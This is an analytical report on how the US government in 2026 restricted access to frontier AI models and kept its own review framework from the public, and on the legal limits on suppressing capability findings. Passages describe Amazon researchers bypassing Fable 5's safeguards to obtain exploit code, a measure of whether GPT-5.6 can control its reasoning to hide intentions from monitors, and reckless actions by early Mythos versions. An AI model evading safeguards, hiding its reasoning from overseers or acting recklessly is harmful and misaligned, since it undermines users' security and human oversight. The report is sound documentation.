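Protect Democracy sent its requests on 7 August to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce bureau that had issued the export directive. It asked for the text of the framework and the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the names of the companies involved, and the legal authority for both programmes. It did not ask for the classified tests or thresholds. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it lacked the resources to answer within 20 days. The science office wanted the request sent another way.

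The group sued on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington (case No. 26-3064) and asked for an injunction requiring release of the records by the end of the month. Its lawyers argued that each new model would go through the review under rules that nobody could examine until it was too late to matter. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House held that some aspects of the evaluation legitimately needed to stay secret.

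The science office responded quickly, handing over 132 pages by 15 September, almost wholly redacted. Marcus, who received a copy from Protect Democracy, could learn little from it except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The two sides filed a joint status report with the court that day, and in it the group narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes a September agreement between the two sides and a 30 October letter declining to produce the key documents.

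The letter, which the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote for all four agencies, came with an index of the records it was withholding in full. There were 30 of them, 60 pages in all, as listed in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026):

| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3, 5 |
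| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners cleared for early access | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3, 4 |

In explaining the refusal, officials said they had derived the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. So developers apparently propose existing customers and the government clears them, which would make it hard for an organisation to become a trusted partner without first being a customer. The earliest message dates from 25 June, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework for doing so. This timing fits, since the government was then restoring access to Mythos 5 and OpenAI had agreed to limit its new models to approved partners.

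When asked for records showing the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, the government pointed only to the draft order. The draft dates from three days after Trump refused to sign the May version, and it includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Perhaps officials have a fuller legal analysis that falls outside the narrowed request. Otherwise, the legal basis for both programmes may be little more than the president's general authority to direct his own agencies, which would be enough for a truly voluntary scheme.

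The index contains no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation, although the group had requested what companies were told about them. The terms may be unwritten, or an office that wasn't searched may hold them.

### How well the exemptions fit

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records and lists the grounds on which the agency may refuse. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release the rest where it can reasonably separate the two. Officials claimed that none of the 30 records had a part they could separate and release.

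Exemption 1 protects records that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. It doesn't cover an unclassified document, even one whose release would be damaging, until someone with the authority to classify it does so.

There is decent evidence that the framework was unclassified in early August. Trump's order does not call for a classified one, Constantin reported that officials had classified only the benchmarks and thresholds, and officials had gone through it with invited companies. The most quoted evidence, the White House official's remark about not broadcasting unclassified things, is the weakest. Protect Democracy's lawyers took it as an acknowledgement that the framework was unclassified. They were probably right, given the subject of the conversation, but the official said "things" rather than "the framework".

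Officials might have classified the document afterwards. The general order on classified information, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, allows this even after someone has requested a document, provided that a senior official takes responsibility for each document and the government has not already made the information public. A meeting with invited companies probably did not make it public. But the letter of 30 October warns of "grave damage" to national security, which is hard to reconcile with officials having shown the document to company staff, unless everyone at the meeting had a clearance.

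The framework may instead be mostly unclassified but mention some classified detail, such as the threshold. Exemption 1 would then cover the detail, and officials could black out a few lines and release the rest. That would be the most ordinary outcome in a case like this, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that no part of seven pages on a voluntary programme can stand alone. Later classification seems the most likely explanation, though the evidence is thin, since Bot Mutiny's account of the index gives no date for the document's classification.

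Exemption 3 lets agencies withhold what another statute protects, and officials relied on the 2015 information-sharing act. That law protects threat information that companies give to the government, so that they can share it without fear of publication. The framework, however, went from the government to companies. The exemption could cover a passage that repeats something a company had submitted, but it is a strange basis for withholding the government's own procedures.

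Of the exemptions in the index, Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information, fits best. A company's customer list is a standard example of a trade secret, and competitors would want to see it. But when the government approves a customer as a trusted partner, it grants an official favour, and the public has an interest in such favours that it does not have in ordinary sales.

Exemption 5 covers advice and deliberation inside the government, including communications with the president and with lawyers. It fits the draft order well but the framework poorly, because the White House had announced that the framework was complete, and agencies cannot usually treat a final policy as deliberation. Hammond argued in August that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the agencies "do not have executive privilege". He overstated this, since courts have protected some papers that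 close advisers wrote while advising the president. Still, a document that tells companies how to submit their models is not obviously advice to the president.

A judge can read withheld records in private to check such claims. Judges give officials a good deal of latitude on classification and less on the other exemptions, so classification may be the government's strongest argument in court even though it is the weakest on the facts. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed.

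### Britain and China

Britain kept publishing when the United States paused. UK AISI had publicly assessed Mythos Preview's hacking ability in the spring, and after June it continued to publish about frontier models, including an assessment of Kimi K3. This weakens the American policy, because the pause cannot keep a finding secret if a British institute tests an American model and publishes the result. The pause does leave Americans dependent on a foreign government for official information about products made in their own country, and UK AISI can test unreleased American models only as long as the developers allow it.

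The British institute may publish more because it has more money, but CAISI's small budget can't explain why its reports became so rare after June, since it had published on that budget before then.

Outsiders' knowledge of China mostly concerns people rather than test results. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had discouraged leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers from visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would disclose confidential information about the country's progress. The report relied on unnamed sources and described travel guidance, which is much less than a known rule against publishing what a model can do. Beijing also kept security assessments in its 2023 rules for generative AI, but foreign readers can't learn from an assessment made for a regulator unless somebody releases it.

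Chinese developers have meanwhile published the weights of some of their best models, including Kimi K3. Foreigners can learn a good deal by examining these models themselves, whatever Chinese researchers may not say about them, but they cannot do this with closed American models.

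## Whether a government can stop a developer or researcher from publishing

CAISI is a government agency, so it had to stop publishing when officials above it told it to. Anthropic, OpenAI and the universities don't work for the White House, so officials who want them to withhold a finding need a law, a contract or persuasion. In June 2026 the administration used export law on Anthropic and persuasion on OpenAI, both times to control who could use a model.

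### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to a few Glasswing partners. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

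Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to White House officials on Friday 12 June. Sacks later said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

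At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick. He required the company to obtain a licence before exporting either model anywhere or releasing it to any "foreign person", including foreign nationals inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply, while Anthropic says only that the order took effect immediately. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

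Accounts of Lutnick's reasons differ. Bloomberg's reporters saw the letter and wrote that he gave no basis for the restrictions (The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). Reuters' reporters also saw it and wrote that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. Both descriptions are fair, because he cited a regulation about military intelligence but didn't explain how the models would help such a service.

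Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that other public models could find the same flaws. It later tested eight of them on the exploit that had alarmed officials, and all eight could produce it, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5. These results are good evidence that the reported bypass added little to what attackers already had, but weaker evidence that no one could have developed the bypass further. Anthropic was also not a neutral tester.

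The two sides settled within three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic restored access the next day. The controls lasted 18 days and the outage 19.

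According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls recorded some promises made in return. Anthropic would look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and only approved American organisations would get Mythos 5.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

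Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found nothing new about this kind of letter but called the breadth of this order unprecedented.

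He cited two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Neither provision obviously supports a ban on all foreigners, including Canadians.

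It is harder to say whether a foreigner who types a question into Fable 5 has received an export. Under the deemed-export rule, an American who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's country. But Fable 5's users see only its answers, not its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the Commerce Department explained that potential access to technology is not a release. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, adds that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

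The government could respond by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies, so that access gradually gives the technology away. The Harvard essay argues that a determined engineer can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat sharing the finished program as a deemed export.

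*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the other answer. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's response that helped someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as technology. Under that theory, the government could restrict dangerous responses, but it could justify cutting off every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop them. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters failed.

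Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face. He is right about model weights, which are the technology itself, but the objections are stronger for ordinary use. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

No court had settled the matter when the controls ended. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down, but a week later the directive was no longer in force. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing.

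### The request to OpenAI

On 24 June, with Fable 5 still offline, Altman told OpenAI's staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the federal government's request, The Information reported. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office, according to Quartz (2026). In a memo the next day, Altman wrote that officials were approving access "customer by customer".

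After OpenAI shared its plans with senior officials, Lutnick phoned Altman and warned him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies (The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*). OpenAI announced the limited release on 26 June, and about 20 organisations received the model.

Officials do not seem to have cited any law when they asked OpenAI to limit the model's release. According to a source in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026), OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos, and OpenAI had agreed to the limit as a path towards a public launch. The company said publicly that it did not want such approvals to become the long-term default, because they kept the best tools from people who defend networks. The restriction lasted about two weeks, by De Mooy's count.

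### Access without silence

Neither intervention restricted the publication of capability findings. Lutnick's licence requirement covered "the Mythos or Fable models", and he did not mention test results. Anthropic publicly criticised the government's evidence within hours of receiving the letter.

OpenAI also told the public a good deal about a model that hardly anyone could use. It emphasised that Sol, one of GPT-5.6's three versions, had improved most at cybersecurity, including finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (Fortune (2026)). It also published less flattering results, including a measure of how well the model can control its own written reasoning. A model that can do this easily might hide its intentions from people monitoring it. Sol succeeded 1.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for GPT-5.5, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

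Restricting access can still reduce what outsiders learn. Independent researchers could not test Fable 5 while it was offline, and only approved organisations could check OpenAI's claims about GPT-5.6. During those weeks, the public depended mostly on what the developers chose to publish. But people could still share existing results freely. R Street, a free-market think tank, observed that the directive would not have stopped an American from using Fable 5 and forwarding its output to a foreigner.

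In its 30 June announcement, Anthropic promised to give government partners its threat intelligence reports, which describe how criminals and spies misuse its models, before publishing them. This gives officials advance notice but no power to block publication. Still, Anthropic had just lost its two newest products for 19 days, and it might hesitate to publish something an official disliked.

### The argument over de facto licensing

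"De facto licensing" became the usual name for what the government was doing. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) used the phrase three days after OpenAI's announcement, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still used it in October.

Trump had disclaimed any such system in June. The disclaimer, in section 3(c) of the White House order, covers the "development, publication, release, or distribution of new AI models, including frontier models". "Publication" here means publishing a model, for instance by posting its weights online. Section 3(c) does not protect the publication of findings such as test results, but section 3 gives nobody the power to restrict them.

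The critics' argument is about what developers can safely refuse:

1. The June order makes review voluntary.
2. The Commerce Department has shown that it can force a leading model off the market within hours, under legal powers that predate the order.
3. A developer that turns down an official request cannot know whether such a letter will follow.
4. It will therefore treat the request as an order, and officials have a licensing power that Congress never gave them.

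OpenAI's conduct fits this well. The first of the withheld messages clearing trusted partners has the same date as Altman's memo, and the messages also suggest that the approvals continued into September.

Anthropic's case fits the idea of licensing less well. The company had given the government early access to Fable 5 and had reportedly received its approval, but still lost the model. A licence normally protects its holder, so an airline with a certified aircraft knows that it may fly. Anthropic had no such assurance. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that favours AI safety rules, told Gold that the approach was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". His description seems more accurate than "licensing", and is more worrying for developers.

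The administration's defenders say it faced a specific danger and tried persuasion first. An unnamed official told Politico that officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to work with them. If Amazon's findings were as serious as Sacks claimed, a government with no suitable statute had to use its existing powers. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a transparent and fair process. Rozenshtein and the Atlantic Council also want Congress to write one. Most of the dispute is therefore about how officials use the power rather than whether they should have it.

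### Classification and its limits

An official who wanted to suppress a finding, and not a model, would probably think first of classifying it. The main rules are in Obama's 2009 order on classified information, Executive Order 13526. An official with classification authority may classify information only if it meets three conditions:

1. The government owns it, controls it, or produced it or had someone produce it.
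2. It belongs to one of the listed categories, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security and the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security.
3. Its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, in a way that the official can identify or describe.

Test results from the NSA or a contractor it pays meet the first condition. The flaws that Mythos found in classified networks almost certainly qualify too, even though Mythos is a private company's model, because the government owns the networks and arranged the exercise. That may be why Anthropic has said nothing about them.

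The government doesn't own a system card that Anthropic writes about its own tests, and it doesn't gain control of the original when Anthropic sends an agency a copy. The agency can classify its own analysis of the card, but doing so doesn't make the company's results secret. The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security.

Obama's order covers people who receive classified information officially. The Espionage Act of 1917 applies more widely and, in certain circumstances, makes it a crime to pass on information relating to the national defence without authority. But in *United States v. Heine* (1945) a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports on American aviation, because he had compiled them from lawful sources that the armed forces had never tried to keep secret. A researcher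 who tests a model that anyone can subscribe to has a similar defence.

### Nuclear data and patents

Congress made one large exception to the rule that the government can classify only its own information. Under the Atomic Energy Act, which it passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons are "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified them. The same applies to data on producing the nuclear material for these weapons or using that material to generate energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it. The government interprets the Act to mean that a physicist who designs a bomb component alone at home has created Restricted Data.

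The Atomic Energy Act could apply to some AI findings. If a tester publishes a model's correct, detailed answers about nuclear bomb design, those answers may be Restricted Data, regardless of who or what produced them. A finding that the model answers such questions incorrectly contains little to restrict. The act doesn't cover hacking or biological weapons.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the act as the natural template for a law that would let agencies classify dangerous AI research done outside the government. No such law exists, and the proposal is more about research that advances model-building than about test results.

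The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private work, but only through the patent system. Defence agencies can examine patent applications. If they believe that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep it secret. An order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the right to a patent and face prosecution.

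In 1978 the patent office imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied to patent an encryption device. The university protested, and the office withdrew the order within weeks. A researcher today who applied to patent a new way of making a model attack a network could also receive a secrecy order. But a researcher who doesn't apply for a patent can't receive one, and nobody patents evaluation results, such as a model solving 14 tasks out of 20.

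### Published research under export law

Export rules look more threatening to universities, where many researchers are foreign nationals. If describing a dangerous capability to a Chinese doctoral student were a deemed export, much ordinary laboratory work would need a licence.

In most cases, two exclusions in the Export Administration Regulations prevent the US government from stopping publication. Section 734.7 excludes published unclassified technology and software, meaning material that someone has made available to the public without restricting its further spread. Section 734.8 excludes the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Research is fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish and share such results widely and the researchers have not accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons.

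Under the second condition, a team that agrees to let a sponsor veto its paper on security grounds may lose the exclusion and then need licences to discuss the work with its foreign members. A team that withholds dangerous details out of caution has a related problem, because it doesn't intend to publish them. If the details fall into a controlled category, such as technology for developing intrusion software, the team may need a licence to share them with a foreign colleague.

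The president's power to impose economic sanctions has a similar limit. Congress barred him from using it to restrict "informational materials", which Legion argued include Fable 5 and its answers. The term can reasonably cover a research paper, but applying it to a running model is harder to justify.

### Secrecy that a tester agrees to

Contracts are the most reliable way to keep a finding unpublished, because the person bound by one has agreed to it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to submit his writings for review before publication, but he published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. Although the government did not claim that the book contained secrets, the Supreme Court let it take all his profits in *Snepp v. United States* (1980).

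The nondisclosure terms in the June order mainly restrict the government rather than the developer. Section 3(b)(ii) lets developers show the government their models subject to confidentiality, intellectual property and "nondisclosure requirements". These terms are plainly meant to stop officials from leaking the developer's secrets. A developer could still announce its own test results while the NSA was examining the model, unless it had signed a further agreement.

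To see the NSA's classified assessment, a developer or researcher would normally need a security clearance and have to sign the government's standard nondisclosure agreement, which lasts for life unless the government releases the signer. They may then struggle to prove that a later paper doesn't draw on the classified results. Independent researchers may reasonably decide not to look at the assessment for that reason.

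### What courts have allowed

The First Amendment bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that block publication in advance rather than penalize it afterwards.

In June 1971 *The New York Times* and then *The Washington Post* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The government won temporary court orders to stop them. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying such orders. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people, and later courts have often used his words as the test. So classification alone did not entitle the government to stop a newspaper from publishing. But Justice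 Byron White suggested that the government might be able to prosecute the newspapers afterwards.

In 1979, at the government's request, a federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from public sources and interviews and had never had access to classified files. But Warren thought that the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, and that a mistaken ruling in the magazine's favour could end in nuclear war. He could also rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly allows such injunctions, whereas no statute had allowed one against publishing the Pentagon Papers.

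The government dropped the case that September after another newspaper printed similar information, and Morland's article appeared in November. No appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. *The Progressive* is the best precedent for restraining a technical paper by someone who has not signed a secrecy agreement, but it is a preliminary decision by one trial judge about hydrogen bombs, under a law that applies only to nuclear matters.

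The case closest to AI concerned encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the early 1990s and wanted to publish the source code and a paper describing it. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued, and a federal trial court ruled in 1996 that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. An appeals panel agreed two to one in 1999, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no adequate way to challenge their decisions in court. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they decided it.

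The appeal panel ruled for Bernstein on source code and left open the question of object code, the form a machine runs. Mark and Scher wrongly present the appeal as a setback for the idea that software is speech, on the ground that object code is meant for computers, not people. They are right that the case is no longer binding.

Mark and Scher distinguish between licensing the release of models and classifying AI research. They consider licensing an administrative prior restraint, which courts would probably accept if it had proper procedures and Congress had authorised it. They think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. In their view, classifying research would be a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional unless the government meets something like Stewart's test. Mark and Scher favour both policies, which is some reason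 to trust their warning about classification. They add that courts might give research in a company less protection than research in a university.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the First Amendment status of weights unclear and would build free-speech protections into any licensing regime regardless. If Mark and Scher are right, the government could lawfully keep a model off the market but could not stop a newspaper from describing the model's capabilities. This result would be odd, but it has a precedent from the 1990s, when the State Department let anyone export a printed book, *Applied Cryptography*, that contained encryption source code, but required a licence to export a disk with the same code.

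### A university team and a dangerous result

Suppose a team at an American university builds a replica of a water plant's control system and uses it to test a model that anyone can subscribe to. In 14 of 20 attempts, the model seizes control of the pumps without human help, and each attempt costs about $300. The team has no government contract and has signed no nondisclosure agreement, and two of its five members are Chinese citizens. It wants to publish the success rate, the cost and an outline of the method, but not the attack code.

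The government probably could not stop this paper with any of its legal tools. It cannot classify the result because it neither owns nor controls it. The restrictions on atomic weapons information do not cover water pumps, and the government cannot impose a patent secrecy order because the team has not applied for a patent. The export rules exclude fundamental research intended for publication, whatever the researchers' nationalities. The government could ask a judge for an injunction, but it would have to show that the paper itself would almost certainly cause immediate and irreparable harm. A success rate and a price might help an attacker plan, but they fall far short of meeting Stewart's test.

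Small changes to the facts can lead to a different answer:

| Change to the facts | Tool that becomes available | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| A defence agency pays for the tests under a classified contract | Executive Order 13526 | Classify the results and block the paper |
| A team member has seen the NSA's classified assessment | Nondisclosure agreement | Demand review and remove anything drawn from it |
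| The model designs a nuclear weapon component instead | Atomic Energy Act | Seek an injunction with a statute behind it |
| The team applies to patent the attack method | Invention Secrecy Act | Order the method kept secret |
| The team sends the withheld code to a colleague in China | Export rules | Require a licence for the code if it is a controlled item |
| The paper includes working code against real plants that nobody has repaired | Injunction under the First Amendment test | Ask a judge to remove the code, with an uncertain outcome |

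The government might also restrict access to the model. If it sent the developer a letter like Lutnick's, the two Chinese researchers would lose access. If the developer again switched the model off for everyone, their colleagues would lose access too, and nobody outside the developer could repeat the experiment, but the team could still publish it.

An official could more simply phone the university and ask it to delay publication. Many universities depend on federal grants and may feel pressure to agree, and an informal request leaves the researchers no order to challenge. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may try to persuade private parties to suppress speech but may not coerce them into doing so on the government's behalf. The researchers would therefore have to show that the call contained a threat, which is difficult if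 the official was polite and the university agreed.

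## What AI developers disclosed and what they held back

The university team in that example could test only a model its developer had already chosen to sell. In most cases developers decide what outsiders may use and read, and nobody requires them to explain what they leave out. In 2026 Anthropic published a long account of a model it would not sell to the public. OpenAI sold a model that refused some of the requests it handled best, and published hundreds of mathematical papers by another model that outsiders could not use.

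### A system card for a model that few could use

On 7 April 2026, the day it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages. It was the first the company had written for a model that it was not making generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company wanted to document the model's abilities while it built the next generation for general release.

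Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of its hacking skills, although the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models, did not require this. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's testers worried most about exploits, which are working attacks on a flaw, because the model could turn flaws into usable parts and then combine them into a complete attack.

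Anthropic disclosed a good deal about what the model could do. The model solved all 35 hacking puzzles that Anthropic took from Cybench, a public test, in each of ten attempts. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also disclosed unflattering findings, including reckless actions by early versions of the model and examples of research work in which it fell short of the company's own scientists.

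The section on training gives much less detail. Anthropic described the data as "a proprietary mix" of public information, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It did not give the size of the model or the computing power used to train it.

Anthropic withheld details of its evidence on whether AI had begun to speed up AI research. It combined many test results into one score per model and found that scores rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast after a chosen date as before it, depending on the date. If earlier Claude models had caused this, Anthropic might have had to conclude that AI was compressing two years of progress into one, a danger threshold in its policy. It concluded that human researchers had made the advances, because the people involved said so in interviews. The company called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was least able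 to substantiate in public, because the details were "research-sensitive". It gave outside reviewers more detail.

A published conclusion about safety therefore rests partly on a fact that Anthropic has not disclosed. Anthropic may have withheld it to keep it from OpenAI, China, or both. A discovery that makes models improve faster is what Aschenbrenner meant by an algorithmic secret, and a company would guard it for either reason.

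### Flaws that nobody had repaired

On the same day, Anthropic's security researchers published a separate technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). It explained their test method in enough detail for others to try it with another model. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and gave Mythos Preview a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and had a final copy judge whether each reported flaw was real and important.

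Anthropic also reported that a thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system cost under $20,000, and that one attack that gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. The case for secrecy is strongest for precise findings like these, which include a target, a time and a cost. Anthropic evidently thought it could release them if it withheld the model and the unrepaired flaws.

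Those flaws were nearly all of them. More than 99 percent of what the model had found was still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details. For some of these flaws they published a hash, which works like this:

1. Anthropic writes a document describing a flaw.
2. It runs the document through a public formula that produces a short string of characters. Nobody can practically work back from the string to the document, or write a different document that produces the same string.
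3. It publishes the string straight away.
4. Once the flaw is repaired or a deadline passes, it publishes the document, and anyone can run the formula and compare.

A match proves that Anthropic had the document when it published the string, but not that the document described a real flaw. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that the file could even be empty. Readers have to trust them until they release the document, which they promised to do no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

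This delay is ordinary practice in computer security, and the White House did not prompt it. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out Anthropic's rules and was last updated on 6 March, three months before Trump's order.

By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and maintainers had fixed 629 of them, about 12 percent. In late May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gave a total of 1,596 reported flaws. Anthropic reveals each flaw on this dashboard in stages. It shows only a hash and a date before telling the maintainer, adds the severity and date of discovery after sending the report, and names the software and type of flaw when the waiting period ends.

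Anthropic disclosed less about what its partners found. Its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named 11 partner organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and mentioned over 40 others without naming them. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days and did so after 45. In that update, published on 22 May, it said the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Apart from a few examples (Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious), it gave only totals, because the details could expose users who hadn't yet installed the fixes.

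This did not satisfy everyone. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models, and thought it a big problem that Anthropic withheld details and said only "trust us". About three weeks after the dashboard opened, the security company VulnCheck counted ten flaws that had passed a 90-day deadline without appearing, though the April promise allowed up to 45 more days, so they may not have been late. VulnCheck later made a stronger complaint, that after five months it had seen only two bulk updates to the list of hashes, and that the dates on which flaws were supposedly revealed did not match the dates on which they appeared. A hash is proof only from the day other people could first see it, and Anthropic itself warns on the dashboard that the date beside a hash comes from its own records and can be earlier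 than the date it computed or listed the hash.

Schneier's objection is somewhat weaker than it was in May. By November anyone could look up named flaws in Linux, OpenSSL and LibreOffice, and outside firms had confirmed 94 percent of the 6,376 candidate flaws they had reviewed. But Anthropic chose and engaged those firms, and it sent maintainers 3,225 reports that the firms had not checked. Neither figure shows whether another company's model would have found the same flaws.

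### GPT-6 Astra and the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI disclosed a model's hacking abilities but restricted who could use them. Reuters reported that on 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach "Critical", the top danger level in its own safety framework. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level for hacking. It began releasing Astra two days later, first to selected organisations. According to Axios, only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

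Outsiders can interpret the label because OpenAI has published its definition. Under its 2025 framework, a model is Critical for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. When the NSA calls a model covered, by contrast, outsiders learn only that it has passed a threshold that is not public. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of one type of training on hold until 28 August.

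Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview's hacking skills but kept the model from the public, while OpenAI released Astra to the public and blocked its use for hacking. Timing partly explains the difference. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5 with new safeguards, which researchers at Amazon bypassed within the week.

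On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released, and described them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Next Web reported that many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A mathematician can check such a proof without having access to the model or trusting OpenAI. People have to check the rest, and OpenAI warned that they could contain errors.

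The manuscripts are unusually good evidence of what the model can do at its best, but weaker evidence of how reliable it is, because finished proofs don't show how many problems the model failed to solve or what each attempt cost. They also don't show why OpenAI withheld the model, which might have been unfinished, too expensive to run for customers, useful to keep from competitors, or dangerous in some way unrelated to mathematics.

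### What became scarce after GPT-4

When OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in 2020, it gave the model's size (175 billion weights), the sources of its training data and the computing power used. In its technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld all of these, along with the hardware and the training method. Anthropic's short passage on training in the Mythos Preview card follows the same custom. Outsiders lost several kinds of information:

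- The size of a model helps them estimate what it costs to run, and how hard it would be for a thief to copy and use.
- Training compute lets them check whether a model exceeds a legal threshold, such as the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order.
- The training data would show whether a model had already seen the questions in a test.
- Training methods would help other scientists understand why a model behaves as it does, though they would help competitors too.

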